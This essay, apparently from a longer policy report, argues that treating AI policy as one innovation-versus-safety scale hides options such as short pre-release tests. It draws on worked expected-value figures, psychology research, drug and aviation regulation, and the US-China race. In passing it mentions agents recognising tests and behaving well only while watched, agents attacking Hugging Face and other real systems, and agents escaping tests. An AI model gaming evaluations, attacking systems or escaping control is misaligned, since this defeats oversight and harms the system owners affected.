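A policy can make AI agents safer without making them less useful. If an agent keeps deleting customers' records because nobody limited its permissions, limiting them could make it both safer and more useful. Companies have to trade safety against usefulness once they have made the improvements that help both.

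Suppose a company has a new agent and can release it now, test it briefly first, or wait a year. The numbers below are invented. The benefit and the loss from a disaster, L, are in the same unit, and the expected value is the benefit minus the product of L and the chance of disaster.

| Option | Benefit | Chance of disaster | Value if L = 100 | Value if L = 1,000 | Value if L = 5,000 | Value if L = 10,000 |
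|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 2% | 98 | 80 | 0 | −100 |
| Short test | 98 | 1% | 97 | 88 | 48 | −2 |
| Year's delay | 80 | 0.8% | 79.2 | 72 | 40 | 0 |

The test reduces the benefit by 2 units and the risk by one percentage point, so it is better than immediate release when 0.01 × L is more than 2, or when L exceeds 200. The year's delay reduces the benefit by another 18 units but the risk by only a further 0.2 percentage points, so it is better than the test when 0.002 × L is more than 18, or when L exceeds 9,000. A disaster would therefore have to be 45 times as bad to justify the delay as to justify the test.

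A single scale from innovation to safety hides this difference, because the test and the delay both count as "more safety". Suppose an official considers only immediate release and the year's delay. If L is 1,000, the official would choose release, at 80 against 72, and miss the test, which is worth 88. If L is 5,000, the official would choose the delay, at 40 against 0, and again miss the test, which is now worth 48. Both choices are 8 units worse than the test, although the first looks reckless and the second looks cautious.

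The result also depends on how well the test works. If the agent recognises the test and behaves well only while it lasts, the test might cut the risk from 2% to just 1.9%. It would be worthwhile only if L exceeded 2,000. An official who knows that models can recognise tests would want a better test, which might improve safety more than a longer wait would.

The best choice also depends on who bears the loss. If a disaster would cost the public 1,000 but the company could lose at most 150 before going bankrupt, the company does best by releasing the agent immediately, while the public would be better off with the test. If the company already understands the risk, the disagreement comes from different interests, and explaining AI agents to its executives would not resolve it.

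Calculations like this can't settle every argument. In them, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10, but someone may reasonably want extra protection against an irreversible disaster. Nobody knows the chances to a tenth of a percentage point, but even a rough calculation requires people to say which option they are rejecting and what they think they would lose by choosing it.

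### How the scale could mislead

Public arguments about AI often treat different policy options as one. House Speaker Johnson, for instance, argued against a moratorium when most of the bills before Congress did not propose one. Survey answers can also combine different views. In IST's survey, a respondent who chose a balance between speed and safety might want a short test for every model, a six-month delay, or strict rules for a few dangerous uses.

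Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, argue that debates about AI policy are often reduced to two positions, which hide what each proposal would give up. They built a tool that scores a proposal separately on five aims, so a bill can score highly on several: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The tool measures what a proposal emphasises, not whether it would work, so a bill requiring a badly designed test could still score well on safety. A legislator who used the tool would at least not treat a testing bill and a ban as differing only in degree.

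People may also judge a risk to be smaller when they dislike the proposed remedy, even though the remedy has no bearing on how serious the risk is. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in *Solution Aversion* by showing participants a scientific statement about how far global temperatures would rise, together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the temperature forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market policy. In another experiment, supporters of gun control also played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

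The same could happen with AI agents. An official who believes that admitting the danger would lead to a moratorium has a reason to find the evidence weak. President Trump's "hoax" post fits this pattern, because he first wrote about regulation that would bankrupt companies and then dismissed the danger. But a single post can't show which belief came first.

Hearing about a technology's benefits can also make its risks seem lower. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits tended to judge its risks as lower, although the text contained no information about risks. An official who has just heard how AI will transform medicine might likewise worry less about an agent with access to hospital records. Yet people will probably give more access to agents that are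 more useful.

The framing could also lead people to support "safety" or "innovation" because their party does. In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) showed students either a generous or a strict welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Students who were not told judged the policy by its content. Those who were told mostly followed their own party, whether the policy was generous or strict, and did not think that the party had influenced them.

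It is less clear that this has happened with AI in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes similar language from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to beat China by "outrac[ing] them in innovation", and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, called innovation "our north star". State legislators of both parties had similar worries about AI in 2021, and several Republicans in Congress demanded action on AI agents in 2026 despite their president's opposition. If safety became a Democratic cause and innovation a Republican one, such legislators would find it harder to act.

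These psychological experiments did not involve AI, and their participants were students or members of the public. The closest experiment on policymakers, by Schiff and Schiff, compared messages about competition and ethics, but it measured only state legislators' attention, not their views of the risks. So although the psychological effects are well supported in general, they are only plausible for officials judging AI agents.

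### What happened in other industries

Eguiluz and colleagues call the opposition between innovation and safety a false dichotomy, and point to industries that made technical progress under strict rules. Putting the two on a single scale would be a fair simplification if regulation did reduce innovation by a predictable amount.

Medicines are their strongest example. Thalidomide caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, and the US Congress responded in 1962 by requiring rigorous clinical trials of new drugs. However, the United States had already avoided most of the disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug under the older law. Thalidomide is therefore strong evidence for checking a product before release, but weaker evidence for the requirements Congress added afterwards.

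Critics of the 1962 law complained of a "drug lag", in which patients waited for useful medicines while regulators reviewed them. The objection is serious because regulators have a reason to be too slow. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, newspapers can find the victims, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if it had approved a good drug sooner.

The FDA's later record shows that some of the delay was avoidable. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviews. According to figures that Abiri cites, the median review took 26.6 months before that law and about 9.9 months in the decade up to 2022. Abiri concludes that well-designed procedures can be fast. But by the same figures, patients had once waited almost 17 months longer for a typical decision. If a drug would have saved 5,000 lives a year, a delay of that length would have led to about 7,000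 deaths. The remedy was to fund faster reviews while still requiring them. An AI testing centre with too few staff could cause the same problem if companies had to wait for its approval, so cutting its budget would not necessarily help innovation.

Aviation became far safer under strict regulation. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure, and the figure in the United States and the EU is now about 1 in 29 million, according to Eguiluz and colleagues. The industry grew enormously while safety improved more than a thousandfold, which shows that heavy regulation need not destroy an industry. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from regulation, because engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes.

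The evidence on data protection is less favourable to regulation. Vance complained in Paris that smaller firms faced "endless legal compliance costs" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following months. Some of the lost apps may have misused personal data, which the law was meant to stop, but losses that large probably included some harmless and useful products too.

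The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri summarises, accepts that the GDPR imposes real compliance costs, especially on small firms. But she thinks fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policies and inflexible labour markets do much more to explain why Europe has fewer large technology companies than the United States. Relaxing data protection without addressing those problems might therefore achieve less than politicians hope.

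Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds innovation up, but some of the evidence is weak. One example is Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision. Abiri reports that firms that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as firms outside it, and that taking part raised funding by 15%. The larger figure probably reflects the regulator's choice of promising firms as well as the help they received. Abiri's early evidence about AI includes a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted clear regulation, but the survey asked about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and burdened small banks disproportionately.

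Eguiluz and colleagues' argument has a different weakness. They define innovation as "responsible innovation", so a harmful product does not count as innovation. This removes the conflict with safety only by definition, because safety rules can still make a patient wait two years for a good drug. They also write that no field of major public importance has flourished without a regulatory framework. The early internet complicates this claim. Carvão and colleagues describe how supporters of light regulation credit American policies of the 1990s with creating the modern online economy, while critics blame the legal protections in those policies for the harms of social media.

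Compliance costs could still be a good reason to oppose a particular AI rule. Vance suspected that large companies ask for safety regulation because it hurts their smaller competitors, and sometimes they probably do. This objection is weaker against the new rules on frontier models in California and the EU, which apply mainly to a few large developers. The rules could still affect small firms if a developer raised its prices or restricted what the firms' agents could do.

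These cases do not support a general rule that safety either slows innovation or speeds it up. Data protection rules probably reduced the number of new apps, while the medicines case shows that how much a safety rule slows innovation can depend on whether the regulator has enough staff.

### The race with China

The most influential argument against regulating AI in the United States is competition with China. Its proponents say that China will develop powerful AI whatever America does, that the leading country will gain great military and economic power, and that rules would slow American companies down. On this view, American safety rules could make the country less safe. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if an American lead would last, rules would slow companies enough to matter, and the security gained from leading would outweigh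 the new dangers.

America's lead over China in AI has been short. Abiri cites figures from a website where users compare chatbots' answers, which show the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one falling from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Users' preferences are a poor measure of what agents can do, but in late 2026 the best Chinese models still seemed to be only months behind. Knowledge spreads as researchers change jobs, companies publish models that others can copy, and hackers steal secrets. A country that gives up a safety rule for a few months' advantage may soon face a rival with the same abilities.

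However, even a short lead can be valuable. If defenders get a new model three months before attackers do, they can use it to find and repair flaws in hospitals' software. A lead might also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead and starts to progress at twice its previous pace, while its rival continues as before. After a year it would be 18 months ahead, measured at the old pace. Abiri's figures predate METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so they are of little use in judging this possibility. But many researchers fear that AI that rapidly improves AI could lead to loss of control, so careless racing may be most dangerous when winning matters most.

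Advocates of the race often suggest that regulation would impose limits on American companies that Chinese companies do not face. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But China had required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. This is good evidence that China regulates AI, though it also shows that an approval process can last as long as America's lead over China. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork, and that China had dropped a plan to license every such service in advance. The Chinese government seems to have wanted both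 control and speed, and to have adjusted its rules to get them.

The race makes waiting less attractive in the worked example, but a test can still be worthwhile. Suppose a rival gains ground whenever the company waits, so that the benefit of the short test falls from 98 to 97 and that of the year's delay from 80 to 60. The test is then better than immediate release when L exceeds 300, instead of 200. The delay is better than the test only when L exceeds 18,500, about twice as much as before. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one country alone, but a weak argument against a two-week test.

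A year's delay does much less harm if China waits too. That is a reason to seek an agreement, but only if each country can check that the other is keeping to it. If neither trusts the other, each can cite the other's speed as the reason for its own, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

Finally, leading the AI race protects a country only against its rivals. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, and a lead over China would not have prevented that. Some people who want America to win have long accepted that its own models could be dangerous. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security and also that a pause would hand power to adversaries. A person can hold both views only by treating a pause as a separate option from other safeguards.

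### When alarm distorts judgement

People who fear AI can make the same mistake in reverse by assuming that the strictest policy is always the safest. In the worked example, someone who looks only at the chance of disaster would always choose the year's delay, because its 0.8% chance is the lowest. If L is 1,000, the delay is the worst of the three choices, worse even than immediate release. The delay also harms people if the agent would have helped find a treatment or repair a dangerous flaw in a power station's software.

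A strict policy may not reduce the risk much. A ban in one country could move development to another with weaker rules, and British officials fear that regulation would end their testers' early access to American models. Hickok's warning may be right about some of the changes in the Digital Omnibus. But the proposal covers several laws, and each change needs to be judged separately, because simplifying a form and postponing a safety requirement have different effects.

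Supporters of Vance's speech thought that governments had let fear dominate discussion of AI. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his "full-throated rejection" of European-style, risk-averse regulation. Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed a move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". They have a point, since a summit devoted only to catastrophe may neglect how AI could help a hospital with too few doctors. The businesses that the Chamber represents would save money if governments regulated less, but that does not make the argument wrong.

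Research on regulation supports the broader claim that alarm can distort priorities. Carvão and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that regulators overreact to some dangers and neglect others because vivid examples and political attention influence them as much as anyone else. Congress's response to AI in September 2026 fits this description, because Coxon's resignation caused more visible urgency than the Hugging Face break-in had.

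Events since Vance's speech have not supported the idea that governments were too worried about how fast AI would improve. Most forecasters underestimated progress, and agents have attacked real systems. But faster progress also brings the benefits closer, so each month of delay loses more of those benefits than it would have in 2023. An official who responds to the news by favouring safety more, or innovation more, will miss one of these effects. It would be better to reassess each safeguard's drawbacks and how much risk it removes.

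Early regulation also carries a risk, because the rules may turn out to be wrong. Eguiluz et al. and Carvão et al. both discuss the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, people depend on it and changing it is difficult. Eguiluz et al. conclude that governments should act early with rules they can adapt. This is sensible for a duty to report incidents, which produces information and is easy to repeal. It is less convincing for detailed technical requirements, which may be out of date by the time they take effect.

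### Whether the framing is a cause

Politicians choose how to describe a policy, so the framing may be a result of their judgement rather than an influence on it. Arguments about China have been used before to justify positions people already held. According to Abiri, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Breaking up a social network has little in common with testing an AI agent, so an argument used against both probably isn't what persuaded the people who used it in either case.

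Officials can also change their minds about AI and keep using the same language, and a change in language doesn't always lead them to slow AI down. Trump signed the accord with AI companies soon after his "hoax" post, but kept arguing against regulation. In Britain, Kanishka Narayan gave Parliament an accurate account of the agent incidents while his government continued to promote growth through AI. If the framing strongly influenced what officials believe, such cases should be rarer. But these are only a few cases, and Trump's motives are unclear.

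To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask half of a group of legislative aides to place themselves on a scale from innovation to safety, and show the other half three policy options with their costs and effects. Both halves would then choose a policy and estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape from a test in the next year. If only the choices differed, the scale would be keeping aides from seeing some options without changing their beliefs about the risk. If the estimates differed too, the framing would also be distorting how aides judge the danger. If neither differed, the aides had probably already made up their minds.

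The framing can cause mistakes more directly inside a large organisation, because a leader's judgement determines what subordinates measure. The Department of War's memo requires monthly reports on how quickly its main AI projects deploy their systems, but not on failures or near misses. Suppose an officer notices that an agent sometimes invents the location of a supply depot. Reporting it could delay the project and make the officer look like one of the "blockers", while staying silent would keep the figures good. If enough officers stay silent, the Pentagon's leaders will see fast deployment and few recorded problems, and may conclude that they were right about the risks.
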